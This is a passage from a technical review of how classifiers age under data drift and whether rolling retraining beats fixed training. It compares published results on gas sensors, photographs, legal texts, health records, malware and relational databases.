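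Sun, Sun and Yan (2022), in *Cross-Domain Active Learning for Electronic Nose Drift Compensation*, did the same with a method called CDAL. It scores each target measurement by how much several classifiers disagree about it and how far it lies from the source data, then selects those with the highest scores for labeling.

| Method | Labels per target batch | Fixed source training | Rolling retraining | Difference |
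|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL-DC, classifier disagreement | 20 | 74.9% | 87.8% | +12.9 |
| AL-DC, expected error reduction | 10 | 87.2% | 90.2% | +3.0 |
| AL-DC, expected error reduction | 20 | 93.1% | 93.7% | +0.7 |
| CDAL | 5 | 59.7% | 71.9% | +12.2 |
| CDAL | 10 | 67.1% | 75.9% | +8.8 |
| CDAL | 30 | 77.4% | 83.0% | +5.5 |
| CDAL | 50 | 84.5% | 87.9% | +3.4 |

The two protocols give more similar results as the number of target labels rises, as they did for DAELM-T with 50 labels. The gap between them also depends on which examples are labeled. With 20 labels, AL-DC has a gap of 13 points if it selects measurements by disagreement between classifiers, and less than one point if it selects those that should reduce the expected error most.

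The best version of AL-DC needs 625 labels under fixed source training: 445 from batch 1 and 20 from each later batch. Under rolling retraining it needs 10,330, because the operator already labels batches 2 to 9 in full and AL-DC adds only the 20 from batch 10. The extra 9,705 labels raise average accuracy by only 0.7 points. On batch 10, accuracy is lower under rolling retraining (64.1%) than under fixed source training (81.0%).

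When it selects by expected error reduction, AL-DC is more accurate with 20 labels than CDAL is with 50. Sun and colleagues cite AL-DC but leave it out of their results. AL-DC may be more accurate because it takes measurements from each cluster in turn, which makes it likely that the expert labels at least one measurement of every gas. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rose sharply at around six labels, which is also the number of gases. But the version of AL-DC that selects by disagreement also takes turns between clusters and is less accurate, so this can't be the whole reason. Neither team's results tables include the same classifier with labels for randomly chosen measurements, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the way measurements are selected.

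Both methods also choose which measurements to label from the complete target batch. An operator would have to collect the whole batch, wait for the expert to label the chosen measurements, and only then classify the rest. For batch 6, this could take up to four months. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) warns that active learning can look unrealistically good if researchers ignore labelling delays. A fairer test would request labels only for measurements in the first part of a batch and score only the measurements that come after those labels arrive.

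As in Zhang and Zhang's study, the test accuracies seem to include the labelled measurements, since the published 99.49% on batch 5 matches 196 correct out of all 197 measurements. Excluding the labelled measurements would lower AL-DC's best average under fixed source training by only about 0.2 points, even if the classifier got all 20 of them right every time.

### When retraining is worth the cost

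Rolling retraining also commits the operator to a new classifier for every batch, whether or not the old one still works. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the schedule as something to optimise. For batches of equal size, their cost is

α × (number of retrainings) + the sum of (1 − R[s,t]) over all target batches t,

where s is the batch that supplied the classifier in use at t, and α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of misclassifying a whole batch. Fixed source training and rolling retraining are the two extreme schedules.

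On the gas data, rolling retraining requires eight more training runs than fixed source training. For the support vector machine, it lowers the error rate by an average of 0.29 over nine test batches, which adds up to about 2.6 fewer misclassified batches. Retraining every time is therefore cheaper than never retraining if α is below 0.33, meaning that one retraining, including its labels, costs less than misclassifying a third of a batch. For Jiang and colleagues' nearest-neighbour classifier, α must be below about 0.10.

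A schedule between the extremes can be better than either. In the moving-classes example, an operator who retrains only once, on batch 5, would average 88.0% and get two-thirds of the gain from rolling retraining with an eighth of the training runs. To find such a schedule for real data, a researcher needs cells such as R[5,8], which neither protocol includes.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, also consider which queries the model receives. A company that predicts mansion prices need not retrain when studio apartment prices change. Their method, CARA, estimates how much the old model's errors have grown on data similar to the current queries. In its simplest version, CARA retrains when this growth exceeds a threshold learned from the first 25 of 100 batches.

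On the Electricity data, that version retrained 2.4 times on average across a range of retraining costs and had an accuracy of 68%. Accuracy was 64% with no retraining and 72% with ADWIN, a standard drift detector, which led to 20 retrainings. CARA's total cost was 8% above that of the best schedule in hindsight, compared with 17% for never retraining and 286% for ADWIN. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis describe CARA as more accurate than drift detectors, but ADWIN was more accurate on average on all three of their real datasets, and CARA's advantage was its lower cost.

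Regol and colleagues' method forecasts the missing cells of the accuracy table from the training date, the test date, the gap between them and measures of how far the data have shifted. It retrains if a cautious estimate of the total cost is lower with retraining than without. It had the lowest overall cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA's was slightly lower on the seventh.

Regol and colleagues also calculated the best schedule in hindsight. For the Electricity data, with α = 0.9, this schedule had no retraining and reached 66% accuracy. With α = 0.1, it retrained 5.6 times on average and reached 83%, while their own method retrained 2.5 times and reached 75%. The published costs imply eight periods, so even at the lower retraining cost, it was not worthwhile to retrain every time. These results may overstate the benefit of retraining, because the paper tests a new model on data from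 the same period as its latest training data (R[t,t]), whereas rolling retraining tests it on the next batch.

Both methods save training runs but not necessarily labels. CARA, for example, needs labelled data from every batch to estimate how much worse the old model has become, even when it keeps that model. An operator whose main expense is labels could instead label a small random sample of each batch, and label the rest only if accuracy has fallen. With 64 labels, the standard error for an accuracy near 80% is 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large drop but not a small one.

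## The comparison in images, text, health records and malware

The gas data are unusual because the batches are very uneven and there was a long power cut before the last one. Studies of photographs, headlines, hospital records and software usually cover longer periods and have more even data, so they help show which of the gas-sensor patterns are general. But few of them train a classifier on the previous period alone. Some "fixed" classifiers learn from decades of data before the test begins, and most "retrained" ones keep old examples or continue from an older network's weights.

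### Wild-Time and its two protocols

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) assembles six classification tasks from five datasets and defines two protocols for testing classifiers on them. The first, *Eval-Fix*, trains a classifier on all the periods before a single split date and tests it on every period after. It reports the average result over the test periods and the worst result in any one of them. This is fixed source training with a much larger source, because the classifier learns from several periods together instead of one batch.

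The second protocol, *Eval-Stream*, updates the classifier after each period t and tests it on the next K periods. If A[t,j] is the accuracy on period j of the classifier available after period t, the score for period t is

(A[t,t+1] + A[t,t+2] + … + A[t,t+K]) / K,

and the overall score is the average over t. K is ten years for a task with school portraits, but only one three-year block for hospital records. With K = 1, the test looks one period ahead, as rolling retraining does. With a larger K, it combines fresh and ageing classifiers. In the earlier example of two classes that move together, a classifier trained on one batch scores 92.7% on the next batch but averages 90.6% over the next three.

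Eval-Stream also differs from rolling retraining in its training data, because Yao and colleagues mark every period up to t as a training period in their diagram of the protocol. They also update the same network in steps instead of building a new one each time. On the portraits, the network gets 100 updates per year, compared with 3,000 in total under Eval-Fix. After ten years it has had 1,000, so low scores early in the stream may come from too little training.

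The table gives the Eval-Fix results for ordinary training, which pools the training periods and ignores dates. The last column comes from a check in which the training data also included the later periods. Values are accuracies in percent, except in the row for deaths, which gives AUC.

| Task | Training years | Test years | Training years, held-out data | Test years | Test years, all periods in training |
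|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in yearbook portraits | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use in satellite images | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Hospital readmission | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Topic of news headlines | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Field of preprint titles | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

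Scores fall on every task, from 4 points on the satellite images to 18.5 on the portraits, where accuracy drops from 97.99% to 79.50%. The average fall is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original score, which is less than the 20% given in the paper's abstract. The portrait result has a standard deviation of 6.2 points over three training runs, so a single run could easily have given a much larger or smaller fall.

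A classifier trained on older portraits was more accurate on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, although the later ones are further from its training years. Perhaps some hairstyles of the early 1980s confused the classifier and then went out of fashion.

### A split date chosen for the largest fall

For each dataset, Yao and colleagues tried splits that put between 40% and 80% of the data in the training period, ran ordinary training on each, and kept the split with the largest difference between accuracy before and after it. The 18.5-point fall for the portraits is therefore the largest they found in this range, and a typical split date would give a smaller one.

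Chance adds to the bias. Suppose the true fall were 10 points at every possible date, and each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The largest of six estimates would average 13.8 points. In practice, neighbouring splits share most of their data, so their errors are similar and the bias is smaller. The bias also depends on how many dates there are to choose from. If the percentages refer to time periods, there are about 34 possible dates for the portraits but only two for the hospital records.

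A large fall is useful in a benchmark because it leaves room for better methods to show an improvement. Yao and colleagues chose the dates on which ordinary training did badly, which could make the comparison unfair to it. They still found that none of the 12 other methods was consistently better, and the bias makes this conclusion stronger.

Wild-Time selected its datasets in a similar way, by requiring a substantial fall in performance that builds up gradually. It left out a weather dataset because accuracy on later months was nearly the same whether the training data included those months (47.6%) or not (46.1%). It also left out a drug dataset because performance on it fell suddenly. Because Wild-Time excludes tasks on which performance holds steady, it cannot be used to estimate how often classifiers decay.

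Other choices in the set-up also affect accuracy. Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, tested ordinary training on the same portraits with a configuration from other studies. Average accuracy on later periods was 88.5%, 9 points higher than in Wild-Time.

Researchers can choose another date in the project's code, *Wild Time*. But the public leaderboard, *A benchmark for in-the-wild distribution shift over time*, compares methods only under Eval-Fix. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024), a study of classifiers for tabular data, also used Eval-Fix. Much of the work that builds on Wild-Time may therefore test how classifiers perform as they age but not how they perform when retrained.

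### Harder examples or an older classifier

The last column of the table helps to separate the effect of the classifier's age from that of harder examples in later years. On the portraits, including later years in the training data raises accuracy on those years from 79.5% to 94.6%. By this measure, 15.1 of the 18.5 lost points come from training only on old portraits, and 3.4 come from later portraits being harder to classify. For deaths in hospital, including later years in the training data removes the whole 18-point drop.

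Readmission has the opposite pattern. Accuracy on later patients was 57.2% when the training data included later patients and 61.3% when it did not. The original fall of 11.7 points is therefore not evidence that the classifier had become outdated. The later patients may be harder to predict, or the share who return within 15 days may have changed. Yao and colleagues say the check confirms for every task that difficulty does not explain the fall, but their readmission results contradict this.

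The check has two weaknesses. As Yao and colleagues describe the procedure, the test set contains every example from the later periods, and the merged training data include most of those examples. If the two sets do overlap, the classifier could have memorised some answers, and the accuracies in the last column are too high. Their table for this check also lists 82.0% instead of 79.5% for the portrait classifier trained only on early years. This is probably a copying error, because 82.0% is the result for a different method in the main results.

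### Whether the rankings change

Under Eval-Fix, five different methods each come first on at least one of the six tasks. The contrast between *fine-tuning* and ordinary training is especially relevant to retraining. Fine-tuning trains a network on the periods in chronological order, so its last updates come from the newest data, whereas ordinary training mixes all periods together.

On the preprint titles, fine-tuning is 2.4 points less accurate than ordinary training within the training years but 4.4 points more accurate on later ones. A shorter training window would have a similar effect. On the satellite images, fine-tuning is 10 points less accurate within the training years and about 10 points less accurate on later ones. The fine-tuned model evidently learned the task less well, and the model's age has little to do with the difference.

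Yao and colleagues present the Eval-Stream results as graphs and find that they mostly agree with Eval-Fix. The satellite images seem to be an exception. Under Eval-Fix, methods designed to find features that stay useful across periods average 48.9%, compared with 44.2% for methods that learn from the periods in sequence. Under Eval-Stream, they list the satellite images among the tasks where the first group does not do better. The protocols also differ in the number of training updates, so the age of the training data may not explain the different result.

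Liu and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they trained each classifier once and scored it both on the next period and on all later ones. They compared ordinary training with SWAD, a method that averages a network's weights from many points in its training. On rotated handwritten digits, ordinary training scored slightly higher on the next period (98.2% to 97.9%), but SWAD scored higher over all later periods (94.5% to 92.1%). An operator who retrains after every period would thus have no reason to prefer SWAD, but one who never retrains probably would.

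Their results also differ greatly between datasets. With ordinary training on satellite images, accuracy is 72.4% on the next period but averages 59.8% over all later ones. On the ten-class version of CLEAR, a set of internet photographs, the two figures are 80.8% and 81.2%. Regular retraining could help a lot on the satellite images, unless the later images are simply harder. On CLEAR, there is little sign of ageing for retraining to correct.

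### CLEAR and the full train-by-test table

*The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) sorts photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014 into 11 chronological groups. Ten of the groups have labels, each with 300 photographs for each of 11 classes, such as "computer", "camera" and "bus". The labelled groups therefore all have the same size and class mix, unlike the batches in the gas data. This removes the two largest sources of trouble in the rolling scores. The groups contain equal numbers of photographs rather than covering equal lengths of time, so the time gaps may still vary.

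Lin and colleagues first trained on 70% of each batch and tested on the remaining 30% of every batch, which gives a ten-by-ten table of accuracies. They took separate averages of the diagonal (within-batch accuracy), the cells one step above it (next-batch accuracy) and all 45 cells above it. In a second experiment, they trained on all of one batch and tested on all of the next.

The classifiers usually retain information from earlier batches, either in their weights or in a memory of up to one batch of old photographs. The table compares three methods that train an 18-layer network from random weights with three that train only a linear classifier. The linear classifiers use features from a network that Lin and colleagues had trained on the earliest, unlabelled photographs.

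| Method | Within batch | Next batch | All later batches | Next batch, trained on full batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, protects old weights (EWC) | 76.6% | 74.3% | 71.1% | 77.1% |
| Network, imitates its older self (LwF) | 77.8% | 75.7% | 72.5% | 78.8% |
| Network, restarts every time (GDumb) | 66.0% | 64.3% | 61.4% | 67.4% |
| Linear, memory favours new photographs | 91.6% | 90.5% | 88.5% | 91.1% |
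| Linear, memory samples all past equally | 89.3% | 88.7% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Linear, restarts every time (GDumb) | 85.5% | 85.0% | 84.3% | 85.8% |

Scores fall by 0.5 to 2.3 points when the methods are tested one batch ahead, and the average over all later batches is lower still. The six methods rank in the same order in every column, so testing further ahead does not change which method looks best here. On the gas data, changing the protocol reversed some comparisons, perhaps because the small and uneven batches affected some methods more than others.

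For the fourth method, the accuracy of the classifier available after the first batch falls from about 90% on that batch to 82% on the last. Lin and colleagues do not state the average of this first row, but it would be about 85.6% if accuracy fell in a straight line. Next-batch accuracy is 90.5%, so updating the classifier would add roughly 5 points. The straight line is plausible because, if accuracy fell at the same steady rate from every starting batch, the average over all later batches would be 88.3%, close to the actual 88.5%.

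More training data can matter as much as newer data, even when all batches are the same size. EWC's accuracy is 2.3 points lower when it is tested on the next batch instead of the current one, but training on all 3,300 photographs in each batch instead of 2,310 raises next-batch accuracy by 2.8 points.

Comparing the two ways of filling the memory nearly isolates the gain from fresher training data, because both memories hold the same number of photographs and the classes are equally common in every batch. Favouring new photographs raises accuracy by 1.8 points on the next batch and by 1.3 points across all later batches. According to Lin and colleagues, the memory in the version shown in the table holds only the most recent photographs, so its training data is nearly the same as in rolling retraining.

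Restarting from random weights lowers accuracy. On full batches, GDumb is 11.4 points less accurate than LwF when both train the whole network, and 5.4 points less accurate when both train only the linear classifier. GDumb also keeps a sample of older photographs, so it isn't a pure example of rolling retraining. But the comparison suggests that the rolling protocol may underestimate the accuracy an operator can achieve with large networks, because it discards even basic learned features, such as edge detectors, that hardly change over time.

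CLEAR might understate drift in ordinary photographs. Lin and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find the photographs that best fitted each class, and people then removed the mistakes. A photograph of an unusual new kind of camera could have scored low and never entered the dataset.

### Legal documents

Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024), in *ChronosLex*, used both Wild-Time protocols on six multi-label classification tasks covering British laws, European Union laws and cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their version of Eval-Stream uses cumulative training, with periods of one or two years. It trains on all earlier data and tests only on the next period.

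They object that a single split date may coincide with an unusual event, such as Brexit or the Covid-19 pandemic, that affects one side of the split more than the other. Evaluating from a single starting batch has the same weakness.

The fixed split also leaves a time gap between the training and test data. For the British laws, the training documents end in 2002 and the test documents begin in 2009, because Santosh and colleagues use the documents from the years between to choose settings. Training on those labelled documents as well could presumably improve the results, so leaving them out may explain part of any difference between the two protocols.

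Santosh and colleagues also compared the words in older and newer training documents with those in the test documents, separately for each label. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. In one task on the court cases, the divergence was 0.306 for old documents and 0.247 for recent ones. Old documents also diverged more in the other five tasks. This is more direct evidence of a change in p(x|y) than a fall in accuracy is, because changes in how common the labels are do not affect the divergence in the same way.

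With the same model and equal amounts of training data, newer data generally gave better results. However, training on the periods one after another, from oldest to newest, helped on only three datasets. On the others, the models fitted the recent data too closely. Methods that preserve earlier learning reduced this problem.

### Health records

Health records can shift abruptly when a hospital changes its software. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor et al., 2019) compares models trained once on the earliest years of an American intensive-care database with models retrained every year. The public version of the database conceals the true years of treatment, but Nestor and colleagues obtained them. When the hospital changed its record-keeping system in 2008, the AUC of a random forest that predicted deaths fell by 0.29.

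Nestor and colleagues then combined the raw measurements into clinical concepts, so that a model could recognise the same measurement under a new name. This reduced the fall to only 0.06. Most of the original loss therefore came from changes in how the hospital recorded its data rather than from changes in illness or treatment, a distinction that cannot be made from the accuracy curve alone.

Yearly retraining does not protect a model in the first year after such a change, because all its labelled examples still come from the old system. The next model can learn the new format. The new software resembles the power cut before batch 10 of the gas data in this respect, but the hospital record continues after the change, so researchers can measure the recovery.

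A change in medical coding may also have affected the hospital tasks in Wild-Time. Their inputs are diagnosis and treatment codes from the ninth edition of an international classification. American hospitals switched to the tenth edition in October 2015, during the first test period. If many later records had few usable codes, a classifier trained on earlier records would do badly on them even if the patient population had not changed.

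Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, introduced EMDOT, a framework for comparing training windows. At each point in time, it trains one model on all the data so far and another on a sliding window of recent data, and tests both on every later period. It therefore measures one-step accuracy and ageing in the same experiment, from many starting points.

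On six medical data sources, including tables and images, training on all the history was often best, but training on only a recent window could help on some datasets. This fits the theory of window length.

### Malware and the area under time

Malware gives a classifier an opponent, because its makers change their programs to escape detection. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *TESSERACT*, tested malware classifiers on about 129,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They trained on apps from the first year and tested on each of the next 24 months. To condense such a curve into one number, they proposed the *area under time* (AUT):

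AUT(f, N) = (1 / (N − 1)) × the sum over k = 1 to N − 1 of [f(k) + f(k+1)] / 2,

where f(k) is the score in test period k, usually F1, and N is the number of periods. A classifier with a perfect score in every period has an AUT of 1.

The formula is nearly an ordinary average, but the first and last periods count half as much as the others. For the support vector machine in Zhang and Zhang's tables on the gas data, AUT computed from accuracy is 0.37 under fixed source training and 0.70 under rolling retraining. This gap is 33 points, compared with 29 under an ordinary average, because batch 10, the only one on which retraining lowers accuracy, gets half its normal weight.

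AUT is an average, so it doesn't show how the score changes over time. A classifier whose score falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 has the same AUT, 0.7, as one that scores 0.7 throughout. N should therefore match the intended period of use.

Pendlebury and colleagues also require a realistic share of malware in the test data. A classifier that detects 90% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps has an F1 score of 0.94 if half the apps are malware, but 0.87 if only a tenth are. A changing share of malware would therefore move the F1 curve even if both rates stayed constant, as a changing gas mix can.

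In Pendlebury and colleagues' retraining test, the operator trains cumulatively, labeling all the new apps each month and adding them to the training set. They treat this as close to an ideal, since few companies could afford to have experts inspect every app. Retraining slows the classifier's decline, but the comparison does not show whether training on the latest month alone would have been enough.

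### Relational databases

Peleška and Šír (2026), in *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning*, compared ways of updating models on databases with several linked tables. The 12 tasks include predicting whether a racing driver will fail to finish and whether a user of a question-and-answer site will stay active. Their networks treat each row as a point in a graph and follow the links between rows. At each update, Peleška and Šír used one of four training methods:

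- train a new network on all the data so far
- continue training the old network on all the data so far
- continue training the old network on only the newest data
- continue training the old network on an equal mix of new and old data

The third is the closest to rolling retraining, although the network's weights keep some of what it learned earlier. Compared with a new network trained on all the data, it had a better average score on eight of the 12 tasks, an equal score on one and a worse score on three. Many of the differences are small, such as AUCs of 0.901 and 0.896 on the user-activity task.

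The limit on training steps put the new networks at a disadvantage on the largest tasks. Peleška and Šír allowed at most 2,000 steps per update, with 128 examples in each, or 256,000 examples in all. One task has 3.39 million training examples, so a new network saw less than 8% of them. The continued networks could train for up to another 2,000 steps at each of 17 updates. Some of their advantage may therefore come from much longer training, and a new network with the same total number of steps might do as well.

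To test for drift, Peleška and Šír also trained new networks on the data up to successive dates and tested all of them on the same final periods. This is like comparing the entries in one column of the accuracy table. Networks with more recent training data generally did better, except on a few tasks. But each later network also had more data, as in Holzinger and Colletti's experiments, so the improvement alone does not show that the old examples had become misleading.

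Peleška and Šír propose a score that covers the range between the two protocols' time gaps. It multiplies the weight by 1 − α for each further test period, so every example counts equally when α is 0, and only the next period counts as α approaches 1. The order of the four methods mostly stayed the same on the regression tasks, with one exception in the racing data.

The racing tasks also show a danger of looking only at the next period. On predicting which drivers will qualify in the top three, the network that continued training on the newest data had an AUC of 0.898 with α = 0 but 0.671 with α = 0.9. Small samples are a more likely explanation for this gap than the network predicting the near future much worse than the distant future. Each period has only about 23 examples, and with α = 0.9 roughly nine-tenths of the weight falls on one period.

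### Comparing the gaps

The next table compares these results with earlier ones that have both kinds of score. Only the gas and tweet results follow both protocols exactly. The CLEAR classifier has a memory of recent photographs, and its fixed score is the estimate from a straight line. The retrained electricity classifier updates whenever a drift detector raises an alarm. The second classifier in the last row also trained on the test years, so that row doesn't test retraining, but it gives a rough idea of how much newer portraits could help. All scores are accuracies except those for the tweets, which are F1 scores.

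The support vector machine on the gas data has a much larger gap than the other classifiers that were actually retrained. The tweet taggers have the smallest gap, possibly because they all start from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, so even the tagger trained on 2014 tweets had probably benefited from newer text. The CLEAR classifier also starts from a pretrained network, but that network learned only from the earliest photographs, so CLEAR is a fairer test of ageing.

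| Study | Data | Trained once on | Compared with | Fixed score | Retrained score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhang | Gas, support vector machine | Batch 1 | Previous batch | 38.9% | 68.0% | 29.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Gas, nearest neighbour | Batch 1 | Previous batch | 56.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 |
| Agarwal and Nenkova | Names in tweets | 2014 | Previous year | 70.2 | 71.7 | 1.5 |
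| Lin and colleagues | CLEAR photographs | Batch 1 | Recent photographs, updated every batch | about 85.6% | 90.5% | about 5 |
| Mahadevan and Mathioudakis | Electricity prices | Initial data | Retraining after drift alarms | 64% | 72% | 8 |
| Yao and colleagues | Yearbook portraits | 1930–1970 | All years, including test years | 79.5% | 94.6% | 15.1 |
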